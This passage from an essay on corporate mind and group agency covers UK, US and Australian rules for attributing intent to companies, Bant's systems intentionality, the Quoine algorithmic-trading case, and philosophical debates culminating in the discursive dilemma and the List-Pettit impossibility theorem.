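JV was John Varley, the chief executive, and CL was Chris Lucas, the finance director. No court found either man guilty of anything, and Varley and the three other executives who stood trial were later acquitted. Varley would be the most obvious candidate for Barclays' directing mind in the everyday sense, but for this transaction his state of mind would not have counted as the bank's, even if he had been dishonest.

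Parliament responded with the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. From 26 December 2023, an organization was guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager committed it while acting within actual or apparent authority. The authority need only cover the type of act, so the organization need not have authorized the crime. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in deciding how to manage them (Mondaq, *The Crime And Policing Act 2026*, 2026).

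Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has extended this rule to every criminal offence. Hargreaves (2026) notes in *Section 250* that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the crime. A company can still be convicted under the directing-mind rule instead. Lawyers disagree about whether a company can be liable for an offence committed against it. Mondaq's *Corporate Criminal Liability And Senior Manager Attribution* concludes that it may be, whereas the other Mondaq briefing describes this as untested. Nobody had brought a prosecution under the 2023 version when section 250 took effect.

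Section 250 lets more people's state of mind count as the company's, but one of them must still have committed the offence personally. A fraud by a chief executive would now almost certainly count as the bank's. The manager of one Tesco shop probably still falls outside the rule, since a single shop is hardly a substantial part of the chain. In the ferry case, prosecutors would still have to prove that one senior manager had committed manslaughter.

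### Liability for any employee

American federal courts hold companies responsible for the acts and intentions of a much wider range of employees. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v United States* (1909), the railroad had charged sugar shippers its published rate for carriage to Detroit, and its traffic managers had then secretly refunded part of it, which a federal statute prohibited. The company argued that a conviction would punish innocent shareholders for something that neither they nor the board had authorized. The Supreme Court upheld the $108,000 fine, holding that Congress could treat an employee's acts and intentions within the scope of his job as the company's own. It reasoned that most business passed through corporations, and that immunity for them would remove the only effective means of enforcing the law.

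Later federal courts applied this rule very strictly. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the conviction of the Hilton hotel company because a purchasing agent in Portland had threatened a supplier with a boycott, even though his superiors had told him not to. If whatever an employee intends at work counts as the company's intention, Hilton both intended the threat and forbade it.

A company can also be liable without having a mind. In *Direct and Vicarious Liability of Corporations* (2023), the Australian judge James Edelman distinguishes two routes to liability that are easy to confuse. A court may transfer an employee's liability to the company, or it may attribute the employee's act and mental state to the company and then decide whether the company is liable. Only the second route treats the company as having intended something. *New York Central* is often described as an example of the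 first, although the Court spoke of imputing the agent's purposes to the company.

The rule favours prosecutors, but it still requires one employee who is guilty of the whole offence. It therefore cannot establish the company's guilt when several people each knew only some of the relevant facts.

### Pooled knowledge

*United States v Bank of New England* (1987) dealt with knowledge that may have been split between employees. Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer cashed several cheques at once with the same teller, each for less than $10,000 but together worth more, and the bank filed no report. One employee might have known what the customer was doing while another knew that the law treated it as a single transaction.

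The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew. If one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments and should not be able to plead ignorance as a result.

Adding up the facts that different employees know doesn't show that the company knew what follows from them. Suppose one clerk knows that a customer lives at 12 Mill Lane, and a clerk in another town knows that the police have warned the bank about money laundering at that address. A person who knew both facts would see the connection at once. The bank won't make it unless the two clerks talk or some procedure compares their records. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington relied on similar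 reasoning when it refused to let the government pool employees' innocent knowledge to prove that one of its contractors had knowingly made false claims.

In the Bank of New England case, the prosecution had to prove wilfulness as well as knowledge pooled from the bank's employees. The court allowed the jury to infer wilfulness from the bank's indifference to its reporting duties. That inference depends more on how the bank was run than on what its tellers were thinking.

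### Corporate culture

Under Part 2.5 of Australia's Criminal Code of 1995, prosecutors can prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that it authorized or permitted the offence. They can show this through the board or a senior manager, or by proving that the company had a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" or failed to maintain one that required compliance. The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either in the whole company or in the part where the offence took place.

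Prosecutors have seldom relied on these provisions, so no leading case shows how well they work. In the ferry company's case, the jokes about warning lights would be central evidence under these provisions, because they show what the managers were prepared to tolerate. But "culture" is vague, which makes it hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt. A bank's culture may be scrupulous in one branch and careless in another, and the phrase "led to" could cover a culture whose effects nobody noticed.

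Many Australian statutes use a narrower rule. They allow courts to attribute the conduct and states of mind of officers, employees and agents to the company, but they require a single one of those people to have had the necessary state of mind (Elise Bant, *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, 2025).

### Systems intentionality

Bant has developed a more precise alternative called systems intentionality, which holds that a company's intentions lie in the systems, policies and practices it actually uses. These both reveal and constitute the company's state of mind, so there is no further fact about it to find in a manager's head.

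Bant illustrates this with a cook who follows a cake recipe. An observer can tell from the steps that the cook intends to bake a cake. This is true even if a helper beats the eggs while daydreaming or secretly hoping the cake will fail. If the cook claims to be making cake but produces pancakes, a single batch might be an accident, caused for example by a broken mixer. But if the cook produces pancakes week after week and never changes the recipe, the cook means to make pancakes. Bant treats a company the same way, and its failure to correct a harmful result is part of the evidence of what it intended.

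She distinguishes a general intention to carry out the system from a specific intention to bring about a particular result. A court has to judge the specific intention from the system's features. She also presumes that a company knows the critical features of its own systems, because it could hardly coordinate all the steps by luck. The company then bears the burden of showing an accident or mistake.

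Under this model, the baker's bank in the first section intends to refuse loans to people without property, because its manual tells officers to do so. The loan officer's private sympathy for her is irrelevant. Whether the bank also intends to shut out a whole district of tenants is a question of specific intention. If tenants had complained for years and the bank had kept the rule anyway, Bant's approach would give a court good grounds to find that it intended this too.

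Shane Herbst and Kanaga Dharmananda, writing in *The Australian Law Journal* (volume 100, number 3, 2026), object that the model "asserts that a corporation knows things which it does not". They warn that it could penalize responsible companies and that it leaves open how courts should treat legacy systems, which a company has inherited from the past. The lending rule in the baker's case is one such system. The people who wrote it are gone, and the present directors have never thought about it. Bant allows a company to plead mistake when a system fails to work according to its terms, but this rule is working as written. It is debatable whether the rule's purpose is still the bank's when everyone who had that purpose has left.

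### What the High Court of Australia accepted

Bant's model came before Australia's highest court, the High Court, in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A private college offered vocational courses funded by government student loans. It knew that some people enrolled without understanding what they were signing, or were unsuited to the course. It still removed safeguards that had kept such people from staying enrolled until the date it could claim their fees. JWS's *High Court on unconscionable conduct* reports that the college claimed about A$54 million for such students. The court upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably, in breach of consumer law.

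Justice Gordon wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems", and cited Bant. Justice Edelman took a related view in a separate opinion. He described systems that a company builds "with the authority of senior persons", while Gordon allowed that a system may develop as a practice. The difference affects how far a company's mind reduces to its members' minds. If a system counts only when senior people have approved it, a court must again look for those people. Bant objects that this would let a company deny knowledge of a long-standing malpractice because its senior officers were unaware of it, even if the company's training and bonuses had encouraged it.

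Accounts differ on how much support the court gave Bant's model. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, says Justices Steward and Beech-Jones supported Gordon's reasoning. Bant herself says only that this is arguable, and calls the court's endorsement "necessarily partial and constrained". The seven judges issued no joint majority opinion adopting her model. The case also concerned a civil statute, so it does not establish how intent should be proved in a criminal trial.

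The court also upheld the finding that Mr Wills, the college's acting chief executive for part of the period, was knowingly concerned in the breach. The judges did not need his state of mind to reason about the college's systems, but the case does not test the model on a company in which no senior person knew what was happening.

Lower courts have started to use systems intentionality. According to a University of Western Australia record of *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026), a judge in Victoria approved it in April 2026 as a way to prove the mental state behind a public body's abuse of its office. Yet an article in the legal magazine LSJ still starts from the conventional view that a corporation "can only think and act through human actors", then reports the High Court's change of direction.

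### When a program makes the trade

In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cut off its supply of outside prices. The exchange's software wrongly flagged some customers as unable to cover their debts and automatically bought ether for them. A program run by the trading firm B2C2 was offering ether at about ten bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. B2C2's programmer had set this fallback price for times when the program lacked market data. The trades went through before anyone noticed, and Quoine cancelled them the next day.

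B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the contracts were void because the buyers had mistakenly believed that the platform would prevent trades at such prices, and B2C2 knew or ought to have known of the mistake. But no one at B2C2 was watching when the contracts formed, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

The trial court looked to the programmer's knowledge, as Kingsley Napley reports, and the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* describes the test as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that mistake. The trial court had considered only what he knew when he wrote the software, but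 the Court of Appeal considered his knowledge up to the time of the contract. By four to one, the appeal judges held that he had no such knowledge and that Quoine was liable. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades.

The test works well when one identifiable person wrote the program and still runs it. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that the judgment concerned deterministic algorithms, which always produce the same output from the same input. The test is harder to apply to a program with fifty authors, none of whom knew how the others' parts would interact. Bant thinks it often makes little sense to search for a responsible person in such cases, and would instead look at the program's default settings and the choices they express. She treats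 the program as part of the means by which the company acts, not as an agent.

### Which rules need a single mind

The rules differ on whether a court must find one person who had the required state of mind before attributing it to the company. This question does not arise under the 2007 manslaughter statute, which requires no state of mind.

| Rule | Where the court looks | Must one person have had the whole state of mind? |
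|---|---|---|
| Directing mind | The people in control of the company, or of the relevant decision | Yes |
| Senior manager | Anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the company | Yes |
| Employer liability | Any employee acting within the scope of the job | Yes |
| *Meridian* | Whoever the purpose of the statute picks out | Usually |
| *Quoine* | The programmer | Yes |
| Pooled knowledge | All the employees together | No, but some employee must know each part |
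| Corporate culture | Attitudes, policies, rules and practices | No |
| Systems intentionality | The systems the company actually uses | No |

Pooled knowledge is less of a challenge to individualism than it may seem, because anyone could work out what the bank "knew" from a complete list of what each teller knew, and that list would contain only people and their beliefs. The culture rule is a mixed case because it covers both attitudes, which belong to the staff who share them, and policies, which can remain in a manual without any of the staff having thought about them. Systems intentionality departs furthest from individual minds, at least in Gordon's version, which does not require senior approval.

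A court can apply Bant's model without showing that a company is an agent. A bank's lending manual may reveal a stable purpose even if the bank never checks whether its loans achieve that purpose and would not change the manual if they didn't.

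## When an organization counts as an agent

Philosophers have tried to say what a bank needs to count as an agent, beyond a manual with a stable purpose. Peter French focused on how a company makes its decisions, while Christian List and Philip Pettit focused on what those decisions respond to.

### French's decision structure

French argued in 1979 that every corporation has a corporate internal decision structure, made up of an organization chart and recognition rules. The chart sets out the offices, their ranks and who may decide what, and the rules mark a decision as the company's own. Some rules are procedural. For example, a bank may require two signatures and a committee minute for any loan above £50,000. Others concern content, because French thought that a company recognizes its decisions "not only by the procedure of its making, but by the policy it instantiates". The lecture notes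 *Corporate Moral Agency* compare the structure to chess, where the chart is like the list of pieces, the rules are like the permitted moves, and a game is more than the moves of any one piece.

The structure lets us describe the same event as three committee members raising their hands or as a bank refusing a loan. The members' reasons may differ from the bank's. Ann may vote no because she dislikes the applicant, Bashir because the chairman is watching, and Carla because she wants to go home. On French's account, if the refusal follows the procedure and carries out the bank's established policy on unsecured lending, the bank refused for a reason of its own, even though none of the three had the policy in mind. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarizes this idea as a subordination and synthesis of individual intentions into a corporate decision.

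This gives sensible results in many cases. An officer who approves a £20,000 loan within his limits and with the right papers has made a loan on the bank's behalf. If he forges the papers and gives the same sum to his brother-in-law, he has stolen from the bank.

Organization charts often misdescribe how companies decide. Suppose the chart assigns large loans to the credit committee, but for years the committee has approved whatever the chief executive agreed to over dinner. If French goes by the chart, he attributes the decisions to a procedure that did not determine them. He would do better to go by the rules people actually follow, as Bant does with systems, and count the dinners as part of the structure.

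Fourie considers the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez's objection the strongest sustained one. Velasquez argued that actions always originate in a corporation's members, and that the corporation only carries out their intentions, although it also shapes them. The chess comparison supports his view. The rules of chess let a commentator say that White is attacking, but the only agent is the person moving the white pieces. Likewise, a rule that lets people describe a vote as the bank's decision doesn't show that the bank wanted anything.

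### Three conditions for an agent

List and Pettit's definition does not mention charts or recognition rules. As List states it, an intentional agent has at least:

1. representational states, which encode how things are;
2. motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be;
3. the ability to act on both kinds of state, so that its beliefs guide how it pursues its goals.

The motivating example in their book is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. Its camera detects which cylinders have fallen, its program gives it the goal of keeping them upright, and its arms stand them back up. The standard for agency is deliberately low so that many animals meet it too.

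A bank can also meet the conditions for agency. Suppose a risk office compiles a monthly report on missed payments, and the board decides that no more than 3 per cent of restaurant loans should be in default. In March the report shows 6 per cent, so the credit department raises the deposit it requires from restaurants from 10 to 25 per cent of the price of what they are buying with the loan. A year later defaults are down to 2 per cent, and the department lowers the deposit to 15 per cent. The report is the representational state, the board's ceiling is the motivational state, and the department supplies the capacity to act. These must work together, and here they do, since the department would have left the deposit at 10 per cent if the report had shown 2 per cent in March or the board had set its ceiling at 8 per cent.

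The old rule against lending without property as security is different because no report influences it. When the bank refuses the baker under that rule, it resembles a person who follows a habit but has forgotten the reason for it. A bank can have such habits and still count as an agent, provided enough of its other conduct responds to information and goals.

The definition also allows one agent to contain another. The credit department may have its own data and its own target, and so qualify by itself. If its staff earn bonuses for the number of loans they make, and they manipulate the figures so that restaurant loans never appear to exceed the ceiling, an observer would predict the lending better by assuming that the department's goal is to make many loans. The board's ceiling would still be written down, but it would not be the bank's goal. The board can't meet the conditions by itself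 if its only information is the manipulated report and nobody carries out its instructions.

An agent's states also have to fit together well enough to guide action. A bank whose committees had concluded both that restaurants were safe and that they were not would have no basis for setting the deposit. (Majority voting cannot always prevent such contradictions, as an impossibility theorem shows.)

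### Behaving like an agent and being one

Outsiders usually see a bank's conduct but not its reports. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought conduct was enough to identify what he called an intentional system. Taking the "intentional stance" towards something means treating it as having beliefs and goals, and predicting what it will do on that basis. Dennett defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. A volcano does not qualify, because geologists can predict it better from heat and pressure.

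This position is called interpretivism, and Tollefsen applies it to organizations in *Groups as Agents*. She starts from the fact that people commonly say governments believe things and companies want things. *Can Fictional Superhuman Agents have Mental States?* (2017) raises the worry that gods might then have mental states too, since people talk about what gods want. An interpretivist can answer that such talk must also yield successful predictions, and that knowing what a congregation thinks its god wants mostly helps predict what the congregation will do.

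List is a realist about agency. He holds that something is an agent if it meets the three conditions, and that successful prediction is only evidence that it does. Suppose a small bank called Northgate keeps no records of defaults and sets no targets. Every morning a clerk copies the previous day's lending terms from a larger competitor. From outside, Northgate looks like a prudent lender that tightens its terms when borrowers get into trouble. It counts as an agent with beliefs about defaults under Dennett's criterion, as long as treating it as one keeps predicting its behavior. List can say that the successful predictions were misleading evidence, because nothing at Northgate tracks whether its borrowers pay.

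An interpretivist might reply that the predictions would stop working. If Northgate's borrowers stopped paying while the competitor's borrowers paid on time, Northgate would keep lending as before. The more varied the circumstances in which the predictions must succeed, the less the two positions will disagree about actual banks.

### The indispensability argument

List's case for realism about group agents has two premises:

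Premise 1: To make sense of how certain organized collectives behave, we have to ascribe intentional agency to them.

The second premise is that if we have to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we are provisionally justified in assuming that it really has that property.

Conclusion: We have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

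List supports Premise 1 with examples from social science. He suggests that a profit-maximizing firm fits the economists' picture of a self-interested agent better than any human does. Scholars of international relations modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. Premise 2 applies a general rule that our best scientific theories should guide our views about what exists. This justification is provisional because the theories may change, or there may be special reasons to distrust them.

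Such models support Premise 1 only if social scientists could not do without them. According to Moen (2023, *Groups as fictional agents*), theorists who model states as agents usually don't believe that a country is an agent. Stoutland (2008) distinguishes two ways to resist the idea of group agents. Eliminativists say that group agents don't exist and that talk about them applies only to individuals. Reductionists accept that groups have intentions but define those intentions in terms of the members' own.

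Economists who described the firm as a nexus of contracts offered one alternative to Premise 1. Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1976 that a firm's behaviour, like a market's, is the outcome of many people's conflicting aims, and that it is a mistake to think of the firm as a person with motives. On this view, the bank never wanted fewer restaurant defaults. Shareholders rewarded managers for low losses, managers pressured loan officers, and the officers asked for bigger deposits.

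This explanation works well for some banks, but the officers' contracts explain only why they apply whatever lending policy the bank has. The economist can then explain the policy itself by the incentives of the managers who wrote it. That will succeed if the policy changes whenever their bonuses do, but it will be less convincing if the deposit keeps following the default report through three changes of management and two changes of bonus scheme.

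Kirk Ludwig objects that a group's members perform its actions, so there is no need for a further agent. When a spokeswoman announces a bank's results, only she speaks, so the announcement seems to be something the bank does and its members do not. Ludwig answers that she is a proxy. The members have accepted an arrangement under which her words count as their announcement, much as a client may authorize a lawyer to sign for him. All of them contribute by sustaining her role.

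Ludwig explains well how one person's act can count as the bank's without appealing to a group mind, which many people find hard to believe in. His account is less informative about which acts the proxies will perform. The loan officer's authority explains why his letter commits the bank, but not why the deposit went up one March and came down a year later. Many shareholders have also never heard of the arrangements they are supposed to sustain. Ludwig can say that they need only accept the general scheme, but then the scheme provides most of the explanation.

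### Moen on groups as fictions

Moen gives the most detailed reply to List and Pettit. He starts from their shared principle that one should ascribe no more mentality to a system than one needs to understand its behaviour. List and Pettit think groups need attitudes of their own because a group must sometimes adopt views that its members do not hold. Moen agrees that this happens, but denies that the group is then in control.

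He offers two reasons. First, a chairwoman who knows how her colleagues lean can choose questions that will produce the answer she wants. Second, voters can misreport their views. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more possible outcomes, every voting procedure except dictatorship is open to manipulation, and Franz Dietrich and List later extended the point to votes on connected judgments. In Moen's worked example, members who care only about the final decision get the one they want whether they vote on it directly or on the reasons for it.

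One of his cases applies easily to a bank. A committee of three votes separately on whether a baker's income is reliable and whether her trade has a future in the town, and lends only if a majority says yes to each. All three believe that her income is reliable, but Bashir and Carla think the trade is doomed and care only about stopping the loan. Neither knows how the others will vote, so each votes no on both questions to improve the chance of blocking it. The minutes record that the baker's income is unreliable, which nobody on the committee believes. Anyone who treats the bank as an agent will conclude that it overlooked obvious evidence, and won't be able to explain why without knowing that Bashir and Carla wanted to stop the loan.

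Moen argued in an earlier paper that treating groups as agents does not help to predict them in such cases. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) concludes that social explanations should drop group agents. List and Pettit say that reducing a group to its members would be like explaining a person by her neurons. Moen replies that group members, unlike neurons, can act strategically.

That is a real difference, and his argument is persuasive for small committees whose members care about the result. It has less force for a credit department that adjusts a deposit when a report changes, since nobody votes there, though a fraudulent report would bring the problem back. Moen also says that an outcome can be read as the agenda setter's construction "whichever way it goes". But an explanation that fits every outcome can't be used to predict any of them without separate evidence of what the agenda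 setter wanted. His false-belief case may only show that some groups are bad agents. If the bank has an auditor who compares the minutes with the baker's accounts, lying about her income becomes harder and the bank's records become more accurate. So even though every procedure can be manipulated, we have to examine each organization to find out how much control individuals have.

### Searle and useful fictions

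A critic may accept Premise 1 and reject Premise 2. John Searle distinguished intrinsic intentionality, which belongs to minds, from as-if intentionality, which is a manner of speaking. A thirsty person wants water, while a gardener who calls her lawn thirsty means only that it is dry. Searle held that collective intentions exist in the minds of individuals, who can each think "we intend to do this", and saw no need for a group mind. Fourie reports that Velasquez later applied the distinction to corporations, arguing that people ascribe beliefs to them only by analogy or because somebody, often a lawmaker, has declared that others should treat them as if they had beliefs.

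The lawn is a poor comparison for List's purposes because soil moisture explains everything the gardener wants to know. She does not need to ascribe desires to the grass, so Premise 2 does not apply. A stronger version of the objection is that the bank's default report represents defaults only because people can read it, as a map represents a coastline only for people who use maps. List can accept this and still say that the report functions as a belief, since it changes when defaults change and the bank's lending changes with it. Searle would answer that it is still not a belief, because no conscious subject holds it. The indispensability argument can't settle this remaining disagreement, which is about whether intentional states require consciousness, as Rupert claims in the first section.

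Another problem for Premise 2 is that social scientists may be using a fiction when they treat firms as agents. Engineers similarly treat water as a continuous fluid, because they could never calculate the path of every molecule, but they don't conclude that it is continuous. On this view, called theoretical fictionalism, group agents are a modelling device that a full theory could do without. Expressive fictionalists instead take talk of group agents to be metaphor, and pragmatic fictionalists take the agency to belong to the individuals who represent or control the group. Pettit rejects all three in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), whereas Moen thinks that each describes a legitimate way of talking.

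The best reply to the comparison with water is that engineers have independent evidence that water is made of molecules. The corresponding evidence about a bank would be that nothing in it functions as a belief or a goal, but in the bank with the default report and the ceiling, we can identify things that do. This reply depends on inspecting the bank, not on the convenience of modelling it as an agent. List's three conditions therefore give better grounds for calling a particular bank an agent than his indispensability argument does.

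### A test based on interventions

Both Northgate and the dispute over Premise 1 raise the question of what an organization would do if something changed. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) turn this question into a formal test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*.

A bank can be modeled in detail, with every employee pursuing his or her own aims, or simply, as a single decision-maker with a single goal. To compare the two models, one could halve the loan officers' bonuses in the detailed model and work out how the bank's lending responds. One would then translate that change into the simple model, perhaps as a weaker desire for loan volume, and work out the lending again. If the two models agree after every change under consideration, the simple one is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. If its decision-maker also always does what is best for its goal, the employees form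 a collective agent.

The condition for a valid abstraction can be written as an equation. Let M be the detailed model and M* the simple one. A function ω translates changes from M to M*, and a function τ translates results. Then for every change y under consideration:

τ(results of M after y) = results of M* after ω(y)

The models may involve chance, so "results" here means the probabilities of the different outcomes. The models must also agree on the results when nothing is changed.

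Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to actor-critic, a common design for learning programs. The actor picks the action that the critic scores most highly, and the critic tries to predict each action's reward. Neither is trying to obtain the reward, but the pair behaves as if it were. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with one reward-seeking agent is a valid abstraction of a one-step version of the design. A bank could work the same way if one employee earned a bonus for choosing loans that an analyst rated highly, and the analyst earned a bonus for forecasting profits accurately. Together they would choose the most profitable loans, although neither would be paid to make a profit.

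Sharing a goal is not enough to make an organization's parts count as one agent. Suppose two branches want their bank to make as much money as possible. The bank earns £1 million if both keep their old software, £2 million if both switch to the new one, and nothing if they differ. If both have the old software, neither can raise the bank's earnings by switching alone, so both may keep it. One agent in charge of both branches would switch both. The one-agent model predicts only the better outcome, while the detailed model allows either, so the test fails. It would succeed if each branch chose on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice.

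They also prove that a group is not an agent in any non-trivial sense if its members keep to fixed policies whatever else changes. The proof assumes, among other things, that the simple model does not merge different pieces of information on which the decision-maker acts. The result agrees with the earlier conclusion about a bank that has only habits.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 1,000 citizens, divided among five countries, voted on how much their countries should pollute. Each citizen gained from pollution at home up to a point and lost from the world total. The simple model treated each country as an agent with a goal of the same form:

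U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

Here q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and A, B and D are numbers that describe the country's preferences. The researchers then weakened citizens' taste for pollution by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to predict countries' new preferences from citizens' new tastes, and tested it on 500 more. Their baseline was a forecast that pollution would stay at its original level.

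They tried three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under a random dictator, the country picks one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Effect on error |
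|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The 95.0 per cent figure was almost guaranteed, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives a formula of exactly the form the researchers assumed for countries. The country therefore acts like a single agent of that kind, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The median result is more informative, because the citizen in the middle may be a different person after each change, and nothing ensured that one stable set of preferences would describe the country throughout. With a random dictator, each draw determines whose preferences the country serves, and no model could predict the outcome of the draw.

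The baseline for these percentages is a forecast of no change, not a model built from individual citizens. In this simulation, the individual-level model generates the true answers, so it would make no errors. The results therefore show that describing countries as agents can be accurate, but not that it is necessary. Moen could accept every number in the table and still call the countries useful theoretical fictions. Jørgensen and colleagues claim only practical advantages for the simple model, for example when the detailed one is unknown or would take too long to compute.

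They also don't claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency. The test doesn't depend on what happens inside the group, so Northgate would pass if every change under consideration affected its own borrowers and its competitor's borrowers alike. A market might also pass, though it has no procedure for making decisions. Even a stone counts as an agent if everything satisfies its supposed goal equally, so the researchers have to add that a non-trivial agent behaves differently in at least some different circumstances.

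Applying the test to a real bank would be harder than simulating five countries, since nobody has a model of the aims of four thousand employees. An investigator could still use a weaker version by writing down what a lender with the bank's stated goals would do if restaurant defaults doubled, or if the board raised its ceiling, and then waiting for one of these things to happen. This test would expose Northgate the first time its own borrowers got into trouble and the competitor's did not.

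## How a group can decide what no member believes

When a group votes, it can contradict itself even if every member reasons perfectly, and this can happen with only three members. The best-known argument that groups have minds of their own starts from this problem.

Ann, Bashir and Carla sit on a bank's credit committee. Their rule is to grant a loan if the borrower is solvent, the collateral is sound and the interest covers the risk, and otherwise to refuse it. A printer has applied for £80,000 to buy a press. All three have studied her file, and they vote honestly.

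| | Is she solvent? | Is the collateral sound? | Is the price right? | Grant the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bashir | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member accepts only two of the three conditions and so would refuse the loan. But each condition gets two votes out of three. Under a premise-based procedure, the committee votes on the reasons for the decision and lets the conclusion follow from the results. The committee therefore lends the printer £80,000, although all three members think it shouldn't.

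Nobody has made a mistake in logic. Ann and Carla form the majority on solvency, Ann and Bashir on the collateral, and Bashir and Carla on the price, so no one belongs to all three majorities.

Nine yes-or-no votes can fall in 512 ways, and a premise-based committee lends in 64 of them. In 42 of those 64, most members would refuse the loan, and in 6 of them all three would. These counts don't predict how often each pattern will occur. Colleagues who share their training and discuss the file tend to agree, which makes conflicts between the committee's decision and its members' views rarer.

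### From the courtroom to the discursive dilemma

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts in 1986. In their standard example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and conduct that breached it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach. Another thinks the conduct would have been a breach, but finds no valid contract. The third finds both. A majority therefore accepts each requirement, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable. Legal scholars called this the doctrinal paradox, because legal doctrine determines which questions the judges must settle to reach a verdict.

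Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, cites the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949). Congress had allowed residents of Washington, D.C. to sue citizens of the states in federal court. Three justices thought Congress could do this under its power to govern the District. Two others rejected that argument but thought the District counted as a state for this purpose. The remaining four rejected both arguments. A majority therefore rejected each argument, the first by six to three and the second by seven to two, but the court upheld the statute by five to four. Justice Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result".

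Pettit renamed the problem the discursive dilemma because it doesn't depend on legal doctrine and can arise in any group that wants reasons for its decisions. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will give it up if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. As with the printer, a majority can accept each reason while nobody favours giving up the rise.

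### The List-Pettit theorem

List and Pettit proved that a large class of voting rules fails in the same way as simple majority. Their theorem concerns judgment aggregation functions, which take every member's full set of judgments and return one set for the group.

The group must have at least two members. Its agenda must include at least two simple propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". The theorem is that no judgment aggregation function can satisfy universal domain, anonymity and systematicity while always producing group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. The terms have exact meanings:

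- Complete: for every proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either it or its negation.
- Consistent: the group never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- Deductively closed: the group accepts every proposition on the agenda that follows from others it accepts.
- Universal domain: the function works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
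- Anonymity: if the members swapped their sets of judgments with one another, the result would stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

Two of the printer's conditions are enough to show the clash. Let P be "she is solvent" and Q be "the collateral is sound". Ann accepts both, Bashir accepts only Q, and Carla accepts only P. Bashir and Carla therefore accept "not both P and Q", which means each of the three propositions has two supporters. Anonymity means only the number of supporters can matter, and systematicity means the same number must lead to the same verdict on every proposition. So the group must accept all three or none.

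Suppose the group accepts P, Q, and "not both P and Q". If its judgments are deductively closed, it must also accept "P and Q", which contradicts "not both P and Q", so its judgments are inconsistent. Now suppose it accepts none of the three. If its judgments are complete, it must accept "P and Q", because it doesn't accept "not both P and Q". But "P and Q" implies P, which the group doesn't accept, so its judgments are not deductively closed.

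The same argument works for larger groups with an odd number of members. Adding pairs of people, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, keeps the three totals equal. In an even-numbered group, half the members can accept "P and Q" and the other half its negation, so the function has to output both or neither.

The proof does not depend on majority voting, so it also rules out two-thirds rules, unanimity rules, and a rule that always adopts the minority view. List and Pettit regard universal domain as hardly contestable and anonymity as compelling, but they admit that systematicity is more controversial. It requires the committee to treat the loan and the reasons for it the same way, but many committees would want to treat them differently.

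### What each way out costs

The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity. The committee gets a consistent set of judgments that it can explain to the printer or to an auditor, but it ignores what its members think about the loan itself. The members must also agree on which propositions count as reasons, and List and Pettit point out that one person may treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion. An experienced lender, for example, may be surer that a loan is a bad idea than she is about any single question in the file, and infer that something must be wrong with the price.

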